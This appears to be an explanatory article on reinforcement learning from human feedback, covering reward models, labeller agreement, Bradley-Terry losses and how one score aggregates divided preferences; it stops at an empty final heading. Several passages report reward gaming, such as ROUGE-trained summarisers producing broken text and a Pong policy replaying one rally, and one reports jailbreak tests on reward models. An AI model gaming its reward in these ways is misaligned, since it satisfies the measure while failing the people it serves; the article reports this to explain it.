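# Reinforcement learning from human feedback: reward models built from human preferences, compared with verifiable rewards

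## Rewards for tasks with and without a checkable answer

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of which answer to a request is better. Training produces far more answers than people could read, so a second model, the reward model, learns to predict people's choices and scores the answers in their place. Researchers at OpenAI developed the method for text between 2019 and 2022. Since 2024 developers have combined it with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each answer, for instance by comparing a number with the known result. The two methods use much the same training procedure and differ mainly in where the score comes from.

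### How a language model learns to answer

If a model is asked for the sum of 348 and 275, a program can mark its answer, because only 623 is correct. If the model is asked for a short summary of a letter in which a landlord tells a tenant that the rent will rise in May and that someone will come to inspect the boiler, many different summaries would be good. A program can't mark them against a single correct answer, so a reader has to decide which one is better.

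A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. The probability of a whole text $s$ is the product of these steps:

$$p(s) = \prod_t p(s_t \mid s_{<t})$$

Pretraining adjusts a model's parameters to make the tokens in a very large body of human-written text more probable. The model learns grammar, facts and some ability to reason, but it does not reliably learn to do what a user asks. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) noted in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that predicting the next token of a web page is a different objective from following instructions helpfully and safely. For example, a pretrained model given a landlord's letter about a boiler may simply add another paragraph to the letter.

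The usual next step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). People write example answers, and the model trains on them with the same next-token objective. The example answer is "623" for the sum and a contractor's summary for the letter. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* that this objective does not distinguish a serious error, such as an invented fact, from a harmless one, such as a different choice of synonym. It also trains the model to imitate poor examples along with good ones. Good examples are also expensive. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in the survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, observe that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

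Reinforcement learning needs no example answer. It treats the language model as a policy, a rule $\pi(y \mid x)$ that gives the probability of each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$. The policy produces some answers, each answer receives a number called the reward, $r(x, y)$, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that answers with high rewards become more likely. Over many rounds the aim is to make the average reward as large as possible:

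$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\,r(x, y)\,]$$

The formula leaves open how anyone obtains $r$. For the sum this is easy. For the letter it is most of the work.

### Two sources of reward

A verifiable reward is one that a program computes by checking the answer. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on an open training recipe for language models, defines it as a fixed positive number if the answer is correct and zero otherwise. To mark the sum, the program extracts the final number from the model's answer and compares it with 623. A task can have a verifiable reward even if it has many right answers. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the example of a function that returns Fibonacci numbers. A programmer could write it in many ways, and the program can check any version by running a few tests, such as whether the tenth number is 55. Lambert,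 who was on the team that coined the name RLVR, recalls that they first planned to call the rewards "ground truth" rewards. That name fits a sum with a known result better than it fits code, which is checked by running tests rather than by comparing it with a reference answer.

The summary calls for subjective evaluation, which here means that the standard is a person's judgement and that competent people may differ. Any careful reader will still reject a summary that wrongly tells the tenant the rent will fall. But if one accurate summary gives the exact new rent and leaves out the boiler, while another mentions both the rent and the boiler but gives no figure, some readers will prefer the first and others the second. No further fact about the letter would settle which is better.

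Such disagreement occurs even among the researchers who designed the task. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues picked the best of four short texts and agreed with one another about 60% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. When Stiennon and colleagues compared summaries two at a time, they agreed with each other 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Some of the disagreement is probably due to carelessness or fatigue and some to real differences in taste, but an agreement rate alone doesn't show how much comes from each. Whatever the cause, the disagreement means that no scoring rule for summaries can agree with every judge.

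RLHF uses these judgements as training data. A preference comparison is a person's choice of the best of two or more answers to the same prompt. A reward model learns from many such choices to give any answer a score, so that the answers people preferred tend to score higher than the ones they passed over. It can then score a summary that no person has seen. Its scores predict the preferences of the people who supplied the comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues stated that their procedure fitted a model to the preferences of a specific group, mostly their hired labellers and themselves, and not to "human values" in any broader sense.

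### Word overlap as a reward

Programmatic rewards for text are older than RLHF. When Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues at Facebook wrote *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015), researchers trained models to predict the next word, then judged the finished text with automatic scores such as BLEU and ROUGE. Ordinary training could not optimise these scores directly because they are not differentiable, so a small change in the model's parameters gives no smooth change in the score for the algorithm to follow. Reinforcement learning does not need a differentiable score, so the team used the scores themselves as the reward for summarisation, translation and image captioning. Their models beat models that had learned only to predict the next word.

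BLEU and ROUGE both measure the overlap between the model's text and a human-written reference text. BLEU, the usual measure for translation, measures what share of the model's word sequences, up to four words long, also appear in the reference, and lowers the score if the text is too short. ROUGE, the usual measure for summaries, is a family of scores. ROUGE-1 compares single words, and ROUGE-2 compares pairs of neighbouring words. In the version that Ranzato and colleagues used, ROUGE-2 is the share of the reference's word pairs that appear in the model's text.

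Scoring a summary by the word pairs it shares with a reference can rank a wrong summary above a correct one. Suppose the reference summary of the landlord's letter is "the rent goes up in May", which contains five word pairs. The summary "the rent goes up in June" shares four of them and scores 0.8, although it gets the date wrong. "From May you will pay more" is correct but shares none of them, so it scores zero.

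Experiments soon ran into the same problem. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) reports a test on English-to-French translation with eight models working together. Reinforcement learning on a BLEU-based reward raised the BLEU score from 40.35 to 41.16, but the average score from human raters, on a scale from 0 to 6, went from 4.46 to 4.44. The comparison covered only 500 sentences and the gain in BLEU was small, so the raters could have missed a slight improvement. Google left reinforcement learning out of its experiments on production data because it was unclear whether the training improved the translations or only the metric.

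In summarisation, training on a ROUGE reward alone raised the ROUGE score but made the summaries worse. *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (2017) compared a model trained by imitation with one trained further on a ROUGE reward, using news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. ROUGE-1 rose from 38.30 to 41.16. Five human evaluators rated each summary from 1 to 10, for a sample of 100 articles. Average readability fell from 6.76 to 4.18, and relevance from 7.14 to 6.32. One summary of a motor-racing report scored 50.00 on ROUGE-1, compared with 41.58 for the imitation model's summary of the same article, but ended with "In 11 races. . The race. To lead 2,000 laps." The ROUGE reward was more useful when mixed with the ordinary next-word objective. Readability then reached 7.04, and ROUGE-1 stayed above the imitation model's.

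### Learning the reward from people

The alternative came from work on games and robots by a team from OpenAI and DeepMind. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to train systems on tasks where a person can recognise good behaviour but can neither demonstrate it nor write a formula for it. Training required hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, too much for a person to score every action. The team instead had people judge a small sample and trained a model to predict their judgements of the rest.

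Three processes ran at the same time. The policy acted in a simulated environment and learned from predicted rewards. A person watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips of its behaviour and said which was better, that they were equally good, or that they could not be compared. Each comparison took three to five seconds. A neural network, the forerunner of today's reward models, kept learning from these judgments and updated the rewards given to the policy. People gave feedback on less than 1% of what the policy did.

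The team first tested the method on tasks with a known reward, which they hid from the policy. On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 human comparisons were enough to come close to ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward. Seven Atari games were harder. With 5,500 comparisons, the policy learned a good deal on most of them and matched or beat ordinary training on some, but it never got past the first level of Qbert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing to watch. In a more telling test with no known reward, the researchers taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips and land upright each time, using 900 comparisons they made themselves in less than an hour.

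In a further experiment, the team collected all the comparisons at the start of training, and the learned reward captured only part of the goal. In the table-tennis game Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to win any, and played the same rally over and over. Collecting new comparisons during training helped prevent this, because people could rate odd behaviour lower once it appeared.

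Ziegler and colleagues extended the method to pretrained language models in 2019, training them to continue a text in a given style and to summarise articles and online posts. They explained that for many language tasks "programmatic reward functions are poor proxies for our true goals", which fits the BLEU and ROUGE results well. In 2020 Stiennon and colleagues concentrated on summaries, using larger models and more closely supervising the people who compared the summaries. Ouyang and colleagues applied the approach in 2022 to the wide range of requests that customers sent to OpenAI's models. Their sequence of supervised fine-tuning, reward model training and reinforcement learning became the standard form of RLHF.

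### The return of automatic checks

Programmatic rewards came back in 2024 and 2025, this time for mathematics and code. *Tulu 3* named the method in November 2024, and Lambert counts OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 as the first successful deployments of such training. These rewards are as mechanical as BLEU, but they measure much more directly what people want. If someone asks for the sum of 348 and 275, a program that checks for 623 measures nearly all of what that person wants, whereas counting shared word pairs measures only something that tends to accompany a good summary. Even in mathematics and code the measure is imperfect, because a model can reach the right number through faulty reasoning, and a function can pass every test a programmer wrote and fail on the next input.

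Automatic checks have not replaced human preferences, because people still ask for summaries, advice and explanations, which are hard to check automatically. Lambert notes that models trained heavily with RLVR still undergo a large amount of RLHF. A newer approach also handles some of these tasks. A person or a model writes a rubric, which is a list of explicit criteria, and a language model judges the answer against each one. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) treats these rubric rewards as a third kind alongside RLHF and RLVR, and notes that they depend heavily on the quality of the judge.

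Developers must decide what to reward, and how much, whether or not a task has a checkable answer. If a model gets a sum right after three pages of needless working, a check on the final number gives it full marks unless the developers also penalize length. For a task without a checkable answer, such as writing a letter, they must choose who will judge the results and what to tell those people about accuracy and brevity.

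Reinforcement learning favours whatever raises the reward, so a score that ranks ordinary summaries quite well can fail on the strange ones that training produces, as ROUGE did with the broken sentences about motor racing.

Verifiable rewards also have the advantage of being easier to inspect. A programmer can read the few lines of code that check for the answer 623 and see what they will accept, whereas a reward model outputs only a score for a summary, such as 1.7, without an explanation.

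Cost also varies by task. Christiano and colleagues estimated that one Atari experiment cost about $25 in computing and about $36 in human labour, based on five hours at the US minimum wage to make 5,000 comparisons. Judging a summary takes longer than judging a two-second clip, because someone has to read the original text first.

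## Collecting human comparisons

Ziegler and colleagues asked people to mark summaries out of ten in an early version of their 2019 experiments, but the marks were hard to use. In principle, marks carry more information than a choice between two summaries, because marks of 9 and 3 show how far apart the summaries are as well as which one is better.

Good labellers often agreed on the order of several texts but used the rating scale differently. If one gives three summaries 4, 5 and 7 and another gives them 7, 8 and 9, someone has to rescale the ratings before combining them. Ratings also drifted, because training kept changing the policy's writing and labellers adjusted to whatever they were currently seeing, so a 7 late in training did not mean the same as a 7 at the start. Ratings were also easy to fake. If most of them are 7s and 8s, a labeller who gives every text a 7 without reading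 it stays close to the ratings of careful colleagues, and a quality check may not detect this.

Asking people to choose between answers on the same screen avoids most of these problems, because they have no scale to use differently and don't need to remember how they scored earlier answers. A choice doesn't record the size of the difference, so a slight preference and a strong one look the same in the data. This loss seems small, since Ziegler and colleagues found comparisons almost as useful as numerical scores in experiments on artificial tasks.

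### Picking the best of four, or ranking up to nine

Ziegler and colleagues showed each labeller four answers to the same prompt and asked for the best one. They used four rather than two because reading the prompt takes time, and a labeller who has read it once can judge all four answers without rereading it. The choice shows that the labeller preferred one answer to the other three, but not how the labeller would rank those three.

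Ouyang and colleagues got more from each reading by asking labellers to rank between four and nine answers. A full ranking of $K$ answers settles every pair among them, which makes

$$\binom{K}{2} = \frac{K(K-1)}{2}$$

comparisons, or 6 for four answers and 36 for nine. These are worth less than 36 separate judgements, because a labeller who misreads the prompt may get many of the pairs wrong at once. The team encouraged ties between answers of similar quality and dropped the tied pairs before training the reward model.

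Before ranking the answers, labellers still gave each one an overall mark from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it contained invented facts or harmful advice. The team used these marks and yes-or-no responses to evaluate its models, and trained the reward model on the rankings.

### Instructions and quality checks

In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues gave labellers short instructions for comparing summaries of online posts. They asked them to prefer a summary that was useful, stated the important points accurately and made sense on its own, and to mark down any that added information. They supplemented the instructions with about 100 comparisons they had made themselves. They gave no guidance on copying, and labellers favoured summaries that copied whole sentences.

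Scale AI, a data-labelling company, recruited the labellers and checked their work. It first taught the task to a few trusted labellers and collected a large set of questions on which several of them gave the same answer. It then mixed these benchmark questions in with the real ones and removed freelancers who did badly on them. This catches people who are careless or have misunderstood the task. It reveals less about how well they judge close calls, because the benchmark includes only questions the trusted labellers agreed on.

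Collecting comparisons while the policy was training weakened the quality checks. The benchmark answers all came from the original model, so as the policy's style changed, an observant freelancer could tell the test questions from the real ones. By the time Scale identified a poor worker, the reward model might already have been trained on some of that person's choices. Ziegler and colleagues believed that data quality was what limited their results, and planned to collect later data in batches, with time to check each one.

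Ouyang and colleagues put more effort into choosing people. They hired about 40 contractors through Scale AI and Upwork, a freelance marketplace, after a screening test with four parts:

- flagging sensitive text, such as toxic, sexual or political content, where the researchers compared each candidate's flags with their own
- ranking answers to customers' prompts, where they again measured agreement with their own rankings
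- writing answers to sensitive prompts, which the researchers marked from 1 to 7
- stating which topics or cultural groups the candidate felt able to judge sensitive text about

The researchers looked for roughly 75% agreement on the first two parts and an average score of 6 out of 7 on the third. They used judgement to make the final selection. The fourth part was a substitute for choosing a varied team directly, since the law did not allow them to hire by demographic group.

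The contractors then received training, detailed instructions for each task and access to a shared chat room where they could ask the researchers questions. The instructions changed during the project. While the contractors were producing training data, the researchers told them to prioritise helpfulness to the user, but for the final evaluation they told them to prioritise truthfulness and harmlessness. This affects how to interpret the results, because the reward model learned from choices made under different priorities from those used to judge the finished system.

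### How often labellers agree

Ziegler and colleagues sent 5% of their questions to five different labellers, and two of the authors later answered a sample of them. Ouyang and colleagues measured agreement among the labellers who produced their training data and among a held-out group who produced none of it.

| Study | Who answered | Task | Agreement | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
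| Ziegler and colleagues | Two labellers | Best of four | 38% for positive tone, 46% for summaries | 25% |
| | An author and a labeller | Best of four | 44% and 38% | 25% |
| | Two authors | Best of four | 62% and 61% | 25% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Training labellers | Ranking answers | 72.6% | About 50% per pair, without ties |
| | Held-out labellers | Ranking answers | 77.3% | About 50% per pair, without ties |

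The main text of the 2019 paper gives 38% and 46% as the rates of agreement between authors and labellers, but the fuller breakdown in its appendix gives them for pairs of labellers. Either way, the labellers did clearly better than chance and much worse than the authors. On summaries, labellers agreed with one another somewhat more often than with an author. The margins of error are wide enough that the difference could be due to chance, but a habit that the labellers shared and the authors did not, such as rewarding copied sentences, could also explain it.

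The figures of 46% in 2019 and 73% in 2022 do not show that agreement rose, because the 2019 labellers picked the best of four answers and the 2022 labellers compared two. Agreeing on one of four is harder, and correcting for chance does not remove the difference. Suppose two of four summaries are equally good and the other two are equally bad. Two labellers who always recognise the good ones, and otherwise choose at random, will pick the same best summary 50% of the time. If they compare the same summaries in pairs, they will always agree on the four pairs that contain one good and one bad summary, and agree half the time on the other two pairs, which averages 83%. The same labellers are then a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement when choosing from four, and two thirds of the way when choosing from two.

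The texts also differed. The four answers in a 2019 question were often very similar because they came from a single model, and the 2022 prompts covered a far wider range of tasks. Ouyang's held-out labellers agreed more often than the training labellers, although they had not taken the screening test. Even this gap is hard to interpret, because the held-out labellers compared finished models that differed a good deal in quality, which may have made their pairs easier to judge.

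### Noise and real disagreement

When labellers disagree because some of them make mistakes, collecting more labels for each comparison helps. If one summary is better by a standard that everyone shares, and each labeller independently recognises this 70% of the time, the majority of three labellers will be right 78% of the time and the majority of five will be right 84% of the time.

Collecting more labels doesn't resolve disagreement about what people want. Suppose 60% of readers prefer the summary of the landlord's letter that gives the exact new rent, and 40% prefer the one that mentions the boiler. Asking a thousand people instead of five gives a more precise estimate of that split, but the minority's answers still aren't mistakes. A developer who keeps only the majority's choice will treat them as if they were.

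The same agreement rate can result from mistakes or from real differences of opinion. Labellers who share one standard and each make a mistake on about 16% of pairs will agree 72.6% of the time, which is the rate among Ouyang's training labellers. Labellers who never make a mistake will agree at the same rate if they are unanimous on 45% of pairs and evenly split on the rest. To tell these cases apart, a developer could ask the same person the same question again later. People who contradict themselves are adding noise, while people who repeat an answer that differs from their colleagues' probably have a different view.

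Ziegler and colleagues also found summaries hard to compare because quality has several parts. A labeller may be sure that one summary has a factual error, another repeats itself and a third leaves something out, and still not know which is best. This makes it hard for even honest labellers to choose consistently, and it makes dishonest ones hard to spot. Averaging more labels doesn't solve these practical problems, so the team suggested giving labellers an easier task, such as describing what is wrong with a summary or proposing a correction. Two people who disagree about which problem is worst may still agree that both problems are real.

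Statisticians have tried to represent differences between labellers in the reward model itself. Liu, Shi and Sun describe a common approach, which gives each labeller a reliability $\beta$. If answer A is better than answer B by an amount $d$, the labeller prefers A with probability

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta d}}$$

For $d = 1$, a labeller with $\beta = 3$ picks A about 95% of the time and one with $\beta = 1$ about 73%. At $\beta = 0$ the choice is random, and a labeller with a negative $\beta$ tends to pick the worse answer. The formula allows for careless labellers but not for differences in taste, because $d$ is the same for everyone. It also gives each labeller one reliability for all subjects, although a nurse may judge medical answers very well and code poorly. Newer models let reliability vary with the subject, or estimate a separate reward for each person or group.

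### Whose preferences the reward model learns

A developer who uses a richer model still has to decide what to estimate. Liu, Shi and Sun list as options an average over everyone, the preferences of a subgroup, those of an individual, and a compromise designed to be robust. The standard method doesn't require this choice because it assumes that all labellers share the same preferences.

Ouyang and colleagues reported that their labellers were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. Of the 19 who answered an anonymous survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. About three quarters of respondents were under 35, and nearly nine in ten had a university degree.

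The researchers' own preferences influenced the comparisons through their instructions to labellers and their answers in the chat room. For example, they told labellers to reward answers that admitted uncertainty, and they suspected that this was partly why the finished model hedged so much. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict the result accurately.

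OpenAI's customers also had an influence, because they wrote about 26,600 of the roughly 33,000 prompts used to train the reward model. Labellers wrote the rest. For most of the project, customers came from a waiting list that had started with OpenAI employees, which tilted the group towards the company's own contacts. Customers may also want different things from the public. The researchers gave the example of a business that wants people to spend as much time as possible on its platform. Labellers could not see how a customer planned to use an answer, so they had to infer this from the prompt.

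To save money, Ouyang and colleagues had only one contractor label most comparisons. That left little information about where labellers disagreed, which is where a single model is least likely to satisfy all of them. The researchers also doubted that the average preference was always the right target. They suggested that developers might give more weight to labellers from a minority group when a text mainly affects that group.

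One experiment suggests that the reward model did not just learn the quirks of particular people. The researchers divided their labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four of them and tested the models on the fifth. The models correctly predicted 69.6% of the choices made by labellers they were not trained on, compared with 72.4% for those they were. This is good evidence that another 40 people hired in the same way would have produced a similar model. It is weak evidence about anyone else, because all five groups had passed the same screening test and followed the same instructions.

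### Expert labellers in 2025 and 2026

Since then, developers have increasingly turned to people with specialist knowledge. Fortune (2025) reported that Scale AI, which started with large numbers of contractors labelling text and images, had gradually added better-paid ones with doctorates, nursing qualifications and other advanced degrees. OpenAI was moving work to newer suppliers such as Mercor, which specialises in finding experts. Mercor was paying doctors and lawyers to train models, according to Axios' *New gig alert* (2025), and OpenAI was reportedly working with former investment bankers and Juilliard music students. Google's "super raters" needed a master's degree or a doctorate, according to a Wired report quoted on Slashdot.

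Experts can give judgements that general labellers cannot. In 2022 Ouyang and colleagues generally told labellers to skip questions that required expertise they lacked, so specialised questions probably dropped out of the data. A doctor can say which of two answers about a drug interaction is correct, but there is no reason to expect two doctors to agree on matters of taste more often than any other two people.

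Much of the current work goes beyond choosing between answers. Deccan Herald reported that Google's contractors reviewed and edited replies from its Gemini chatbot to make them accurate and natural. *Meet the journalists training AI models for Meta and OpenAI* (Deck, 2025) described a freelance reporter in California who worked in half-hour blocks, reading real, anonymised conversations with chatbots and rating the replies against a rubric. Rating against a rubric brings back scores, and people may use the scale differently, though specific criteria should reduce that risk.

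Professionals who evaluate AI output may do work that doesn't require their professional judgement. In the Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them*, a freelance journalist who checked AI-generated videos for blurry or surreal errors said, "I feel like I'm not using journalism skills at all."

Ordinary conversations remain an important source of feedback. In *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, Joseph Cox (2026) of the news site 404 Media used internal documents he had obtained to report that hundreds of contractors rate and criticise ChatGPT's replies to real users. The project's aims include making the chatbot less flattering and less inclined to present itself as human. Anthropic told Cox that it also uses human review to improve its models.

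### Labellers who use AI or choose carelessly

A week later, Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that companies supplying OpenAI's contractors had dismissed several of them for using AI to do this work. Cox drew on internal documents and interviews with three contractors. Some of the projects involve more than 10,000 people. One contractor said colleagues used AI "all the time" and that it was the quickest way to lose the job. Another admitted using AI and showed Cox what appeared to be a termination letter citing problems with the "authenticity" of the work. Mercor, which employed two of the three, said that its contracts prohibit using language models and that it removes anyone it catches.

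Fortune (2023) had already reported that many workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, were using AI to do their labelling. Neither report reliably estimates how common this is, because the evidence comes from a few people and from those who were caught.

Other contractors review the work for signs of AI use, such as repetitive wording, too many dashes or suspiciously fast completion. Their rules forbid automatic AI detectors, which the document describes as unreliable, and require them to judge the overall pattern. They also must not tell the person why they are suspicious, because that would make AI use easier to hide. Most of these clues come from written comments and timing, and a bare choice between two answers has no wording to examine.

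Cox also spoke to a contractor who had worked for various AI companies and either chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst. The contractor doubted that this made much difference among hundreds of other raters, and arithmetic partly supports that. Suppose careful labellers prefer answer A to answer B 80% of the time. If one labeller in ten chooses at random, A's share falls to 77%. If one in ten deliberately reverses the careful choice, it falls to 74%. The preference looks weaker than it is, but labellers still clearly favour A. Benchmark questions should also expose anyone who behaves this way consistently.

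Labellers who rely on a chatbot are harder to catch and may do more damage. A good chatbot will answer most benchmark questions correctly, and people who use the same one will tend to agree, so their data can look better than average. Their mistakes are also biased in the same direction. Suppose careful labellers are evenly split between short and long answers of equal quality, while the chatbot always prefers the long one. If one labeller in ten copies the chatbot's choice, long answers win 55% of the time. Collecting more labels from the same people makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove the bias.

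## Fitting and testing a reward model

In the 2019 experiments by Ziegler and colleagues, the policy generated about two million answers in a training run, while people supplied about 60,000 comparisons for summaries and as few as 5,000 for changes of style. The reward model has to generalise from those comparisons to answers that people never compared.

### Replacing the output layer

A reward model has to understand the text it scores, so developers build it from an existing language model. A language model converts a prompt and an answer into a long list of numbers, called the final hidden state, and its output layer turns that list into a probability for each possible next token. Ouyang and colleagues took a model that had already gone through supervised fine-tuning, removed the output layer and added one that produces a single number. Liu, Shi and Sun write the result as

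$$r(x, y) = \eta^\top \phi(x, y)$$

where $\phi(x, y)$ is the hidden state for prompt $x$ and answer $y$, and $\eta$ holds one weight for each of its entries. In the version of GPT-2 that Ziegler and colleagues used, the hidden state has 1,280 entries, so the new layer is tiny beside the model's 774 million parameters. Its weights start at random and the first scores are meaningless. Training on comparisons then adjusts the new layer and the rest of the network together.

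The reward model can be much smaller than the policy. Ouyang and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to train policies with up to 175 billion, which saved a lot of computation. They also found that training a 175-billion-parameter reward model could be unstable. This was a particular problem because their reinforcement learning algorithm also used a copy of the reward model to initialize the network that estimates how much reward to expect.

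### The Bradley-Terry model

Comparisons record which answer won but give no scores, so fitting requires an assumption that connects the two. The usual one comes from a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. Suppose every answer has a positive strength $s$, and the chance that A beats B is A's share of their combined strength:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{s_A}{s_A + s_B}$$

An answer of strength 3 then beats an answer of strength 1 in 75% of comparisons. A neural network's output can be negative, so the model sets $s = e^{r}$, which is positive for any score $r$. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{r_A}$ gives

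$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. This is the formula for labeller reliability from the previous section with $\beta = 1$ for everyone.

If summary A scores 1.2 and summary B scores 0.2, the difference is 1 and the model predicts that a labeller will prefer A 73% of the time. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the labeller's actual choice. It is $-\log 0.73 = 0.31$ if the labeller picked A and $-\log 0.27 = 1.31$ if the labeller picked B. Training adjusts the parameters to minimize the average loss, which is the same as maximizing the probability of the observed choices. The size of the gradient on each score is proportional to the probability the model gave to the summary the labeller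 rejected, so the unexpected choice of B moves the scores almost three times as far as the expected choice of A.

### The losses used in 2019 and 2022

Ouyang and colleagues applied this loss to every pair in a ranking. For a prompt $x$ with $K$ ranked answers, where $y_w$ is the preferred answer in a pair and $y_l$ the other one, the loss is

$$\text{loss}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}}\, \mathbb{E}_{(x, y_w, y_l)} \left[ \log \sigma\big( r_\theta(x, y_w) - r_\theta(x, y_l) \big) \right]$$

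Dividing by the number of pairs stops a prompt with nine ranked answers from counting for more than a prompt with four.

Ziegler and colleagues had asked for the best of four answers, so they needed a four-way version. If the four answers have scores $r_1$ to $r_4$ and the labeller chose answer $b$, the loss is

$$\text{loss}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{e^{r_b}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2} + e^{r_3} + e^{r_4}}\right]$$

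The published paper omits the minus sign, but minimising the loss without it would teach the model to predict the wrong answers. The fraction is a softmax, which extends Bradley and Terry's idea to more than two answers by setting each answer's chance of winning equal to its share of the total strength. With scores of 1.2, 0.2, 0.2 and −0.8, the first answer has a 53% chance of being chosen. With only two answers, the formula reduces to the pairwise one.

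Ouyang's team at first shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, and the reward model overfitted in a single pass, memorising its training examples and getting worse at predicting new ones. When a labeller ranks nine answers, each one appears in eight of the 36 pairs. Shuffling scattered those pairs through the training run, so the model could adjust to the same text up to eight separate times. The team solved this by putting all the pairs from one prompt into a single training step. This also reduced computation, because the model processed each answer only once instead of once for each pair.

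### Why only differences matter

Adding 5 to both scores in the example gives 6.2 and 5.2, and the prediction is still 73%. Comparisons therefore can't determine the zero point of the scale. Since both answers in a comparison respond to the same prompt, the zero point could differ between prompts without changing the loss, so a summary that scores 1.7 is not necessarily better than a poem that scores 0.9.

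Developers choose a zero point for the reward model's scores before reinforcement learning begins. Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores so that answers written by their labellers averaged zero. Ziegler and colleagues shifted and scaled the scores so that the original model's answers had a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Without this normalization, the size of a typical reward could have changed each time they retrained the reward model, which they did 19 times in some runs.

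Rescaling the scores changes the predictions, although adding the same constant to every score does not. If A's score minus B's doubles from 1 to 2, the predicted probability that a person prefers A rises from 73% to 88%. The spread of the fitted scores therefore reflects how consistently people chose, and rescaling discards that information while keeping the order.

### How accurate a reward model can be

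The usual measure of a reward model is its accuracy, the share of comparisons in which it gives the higher score to the answer the person preferred. Guessing would score 50%. Ouyang and colleagues reported accuracies of 72.4% for familiar labellers and 69.6% for new ones.

These figures look low partly because people disagree, which puts 100% accuracy out of reach. The best possible reward model would side with the majority on every pair and be wrong whenever a labeller held the minority view. How often that happens depends on how disagreement is spread across pairs. Ouyang's training labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. If they split about 84 to 16 on every pair, the best possible accuracy would be 84%. If they were unanimous on 45% of pairs and evenly divided on the rest, it would be about 73%. These are the highest and lowest ceilings consistent with that agreement rate.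 The reward model may therefore have been anywhere from almost at its ceiling to about 11 points below it, assuming the pairs used to measure agreement were about as hard as those used to measure accuracy.

### One score for a divided population

Suppose again that 60% of readers of the landlord's letter prefer a summary that gives the exact new rent, and 40% prefer one that mentions the boiler. A reward model that fits this split exactly scores the first summary 0.41 higher than the second. A policy trained to maximise the score will then always give the exact rent, although 40% of readers prefer the other summary.

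With more than two answers, a reward model can give the top score to an answer that most people like less than another one. Suppose one summary gives only the exact rent, a second covers both the rent and the boiler but gives no figure, and a third covers only the boiler. 60% of people care most about the exact rent and rank the summaries in that order. The other 40% care about the boiler and rank the second summary first, the third next, and the first last.

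| Summary | Share preferring it to each of the other two | Average share | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact rent only | 60%, 60% | 60% | 0.31 |
| Both topics, no figure | 40%, 100% | 70% | 0.62 |
| Boiler only | 40%, 0% | 20% | −0.93 |

A majority of readers prefers the exact-rent summary to each of the others, but the reward model gives the highest score to the summary that covers both topics, because everyone prefers that summary to the boiler-only one. The model predicts that 58% of readers would choose the summary with both topics over the exact-rent summary, but only 40% would. If labellers had never seen the boiler-only summary, the exact-rent summary would have scored highest.

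Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) that this holds generally. "Hidden context" is their term for anything that affects a person's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the person is or what instructions they were following. With unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs, a Bradley-Terry reward model ranks answers by the average share in the table. Voting theorists call this rule the Borda count, in which voters rank the candidates and each candidate earns points for every rival ranked below it.

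The Borda count doesn't reflect how strongly people hold their preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises American students on applying to college. If 80% of its users have high incomes, most will prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Suppose the information is worth 10 points to a student who needs it and −1 point to the others, who find it annoying. Answers that include it have a higher average value, by 1.2 points, but lose 80% of comparisons, so the reward model scores them lower. The team proved that no method can always recover the average value from comparisons alone. Giving less weight to intense preferences can also be an advantage, since it limits the influence of a small group with extreme views. And where hidden context only adds the same kind of random noise to every answer, the fitted scores rank answers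 by average value.

Labellers can also manipulate a Borda count. In the example with three summaries, the 60% majority could falsely give last place to the summary that covers both topics. Its average share would drop from 70% to 40%, and the majority's favourite would win.

Siththaranjan and colleagues looked for the same effect in an Anthropic dataset in which people chose the more helpful answer in one half and the more harmless answer in the other. They tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A reward model trained only on the harmlessness half scored the harmful answer higher for 3.7% of these prompts, but identified the more helpful answer no better than chance. A model trained on both halves identified the more helpful answer 68.2% of the time, but scored the harmful answer higher for 25.1% of the jailbreaks.

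One way to account for disagreement between people is to train a reward model that estimates a range of scores for each answer. Ranking answers by the bottom of the range penalises those that some people would strongly reject. One version of this model cut the jailbreak rate to 13.4%, with a helpfulness accuracy of 66.2%. The method shows where people disagree, but it doesn't settle whose preference should count.

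### Testing before use

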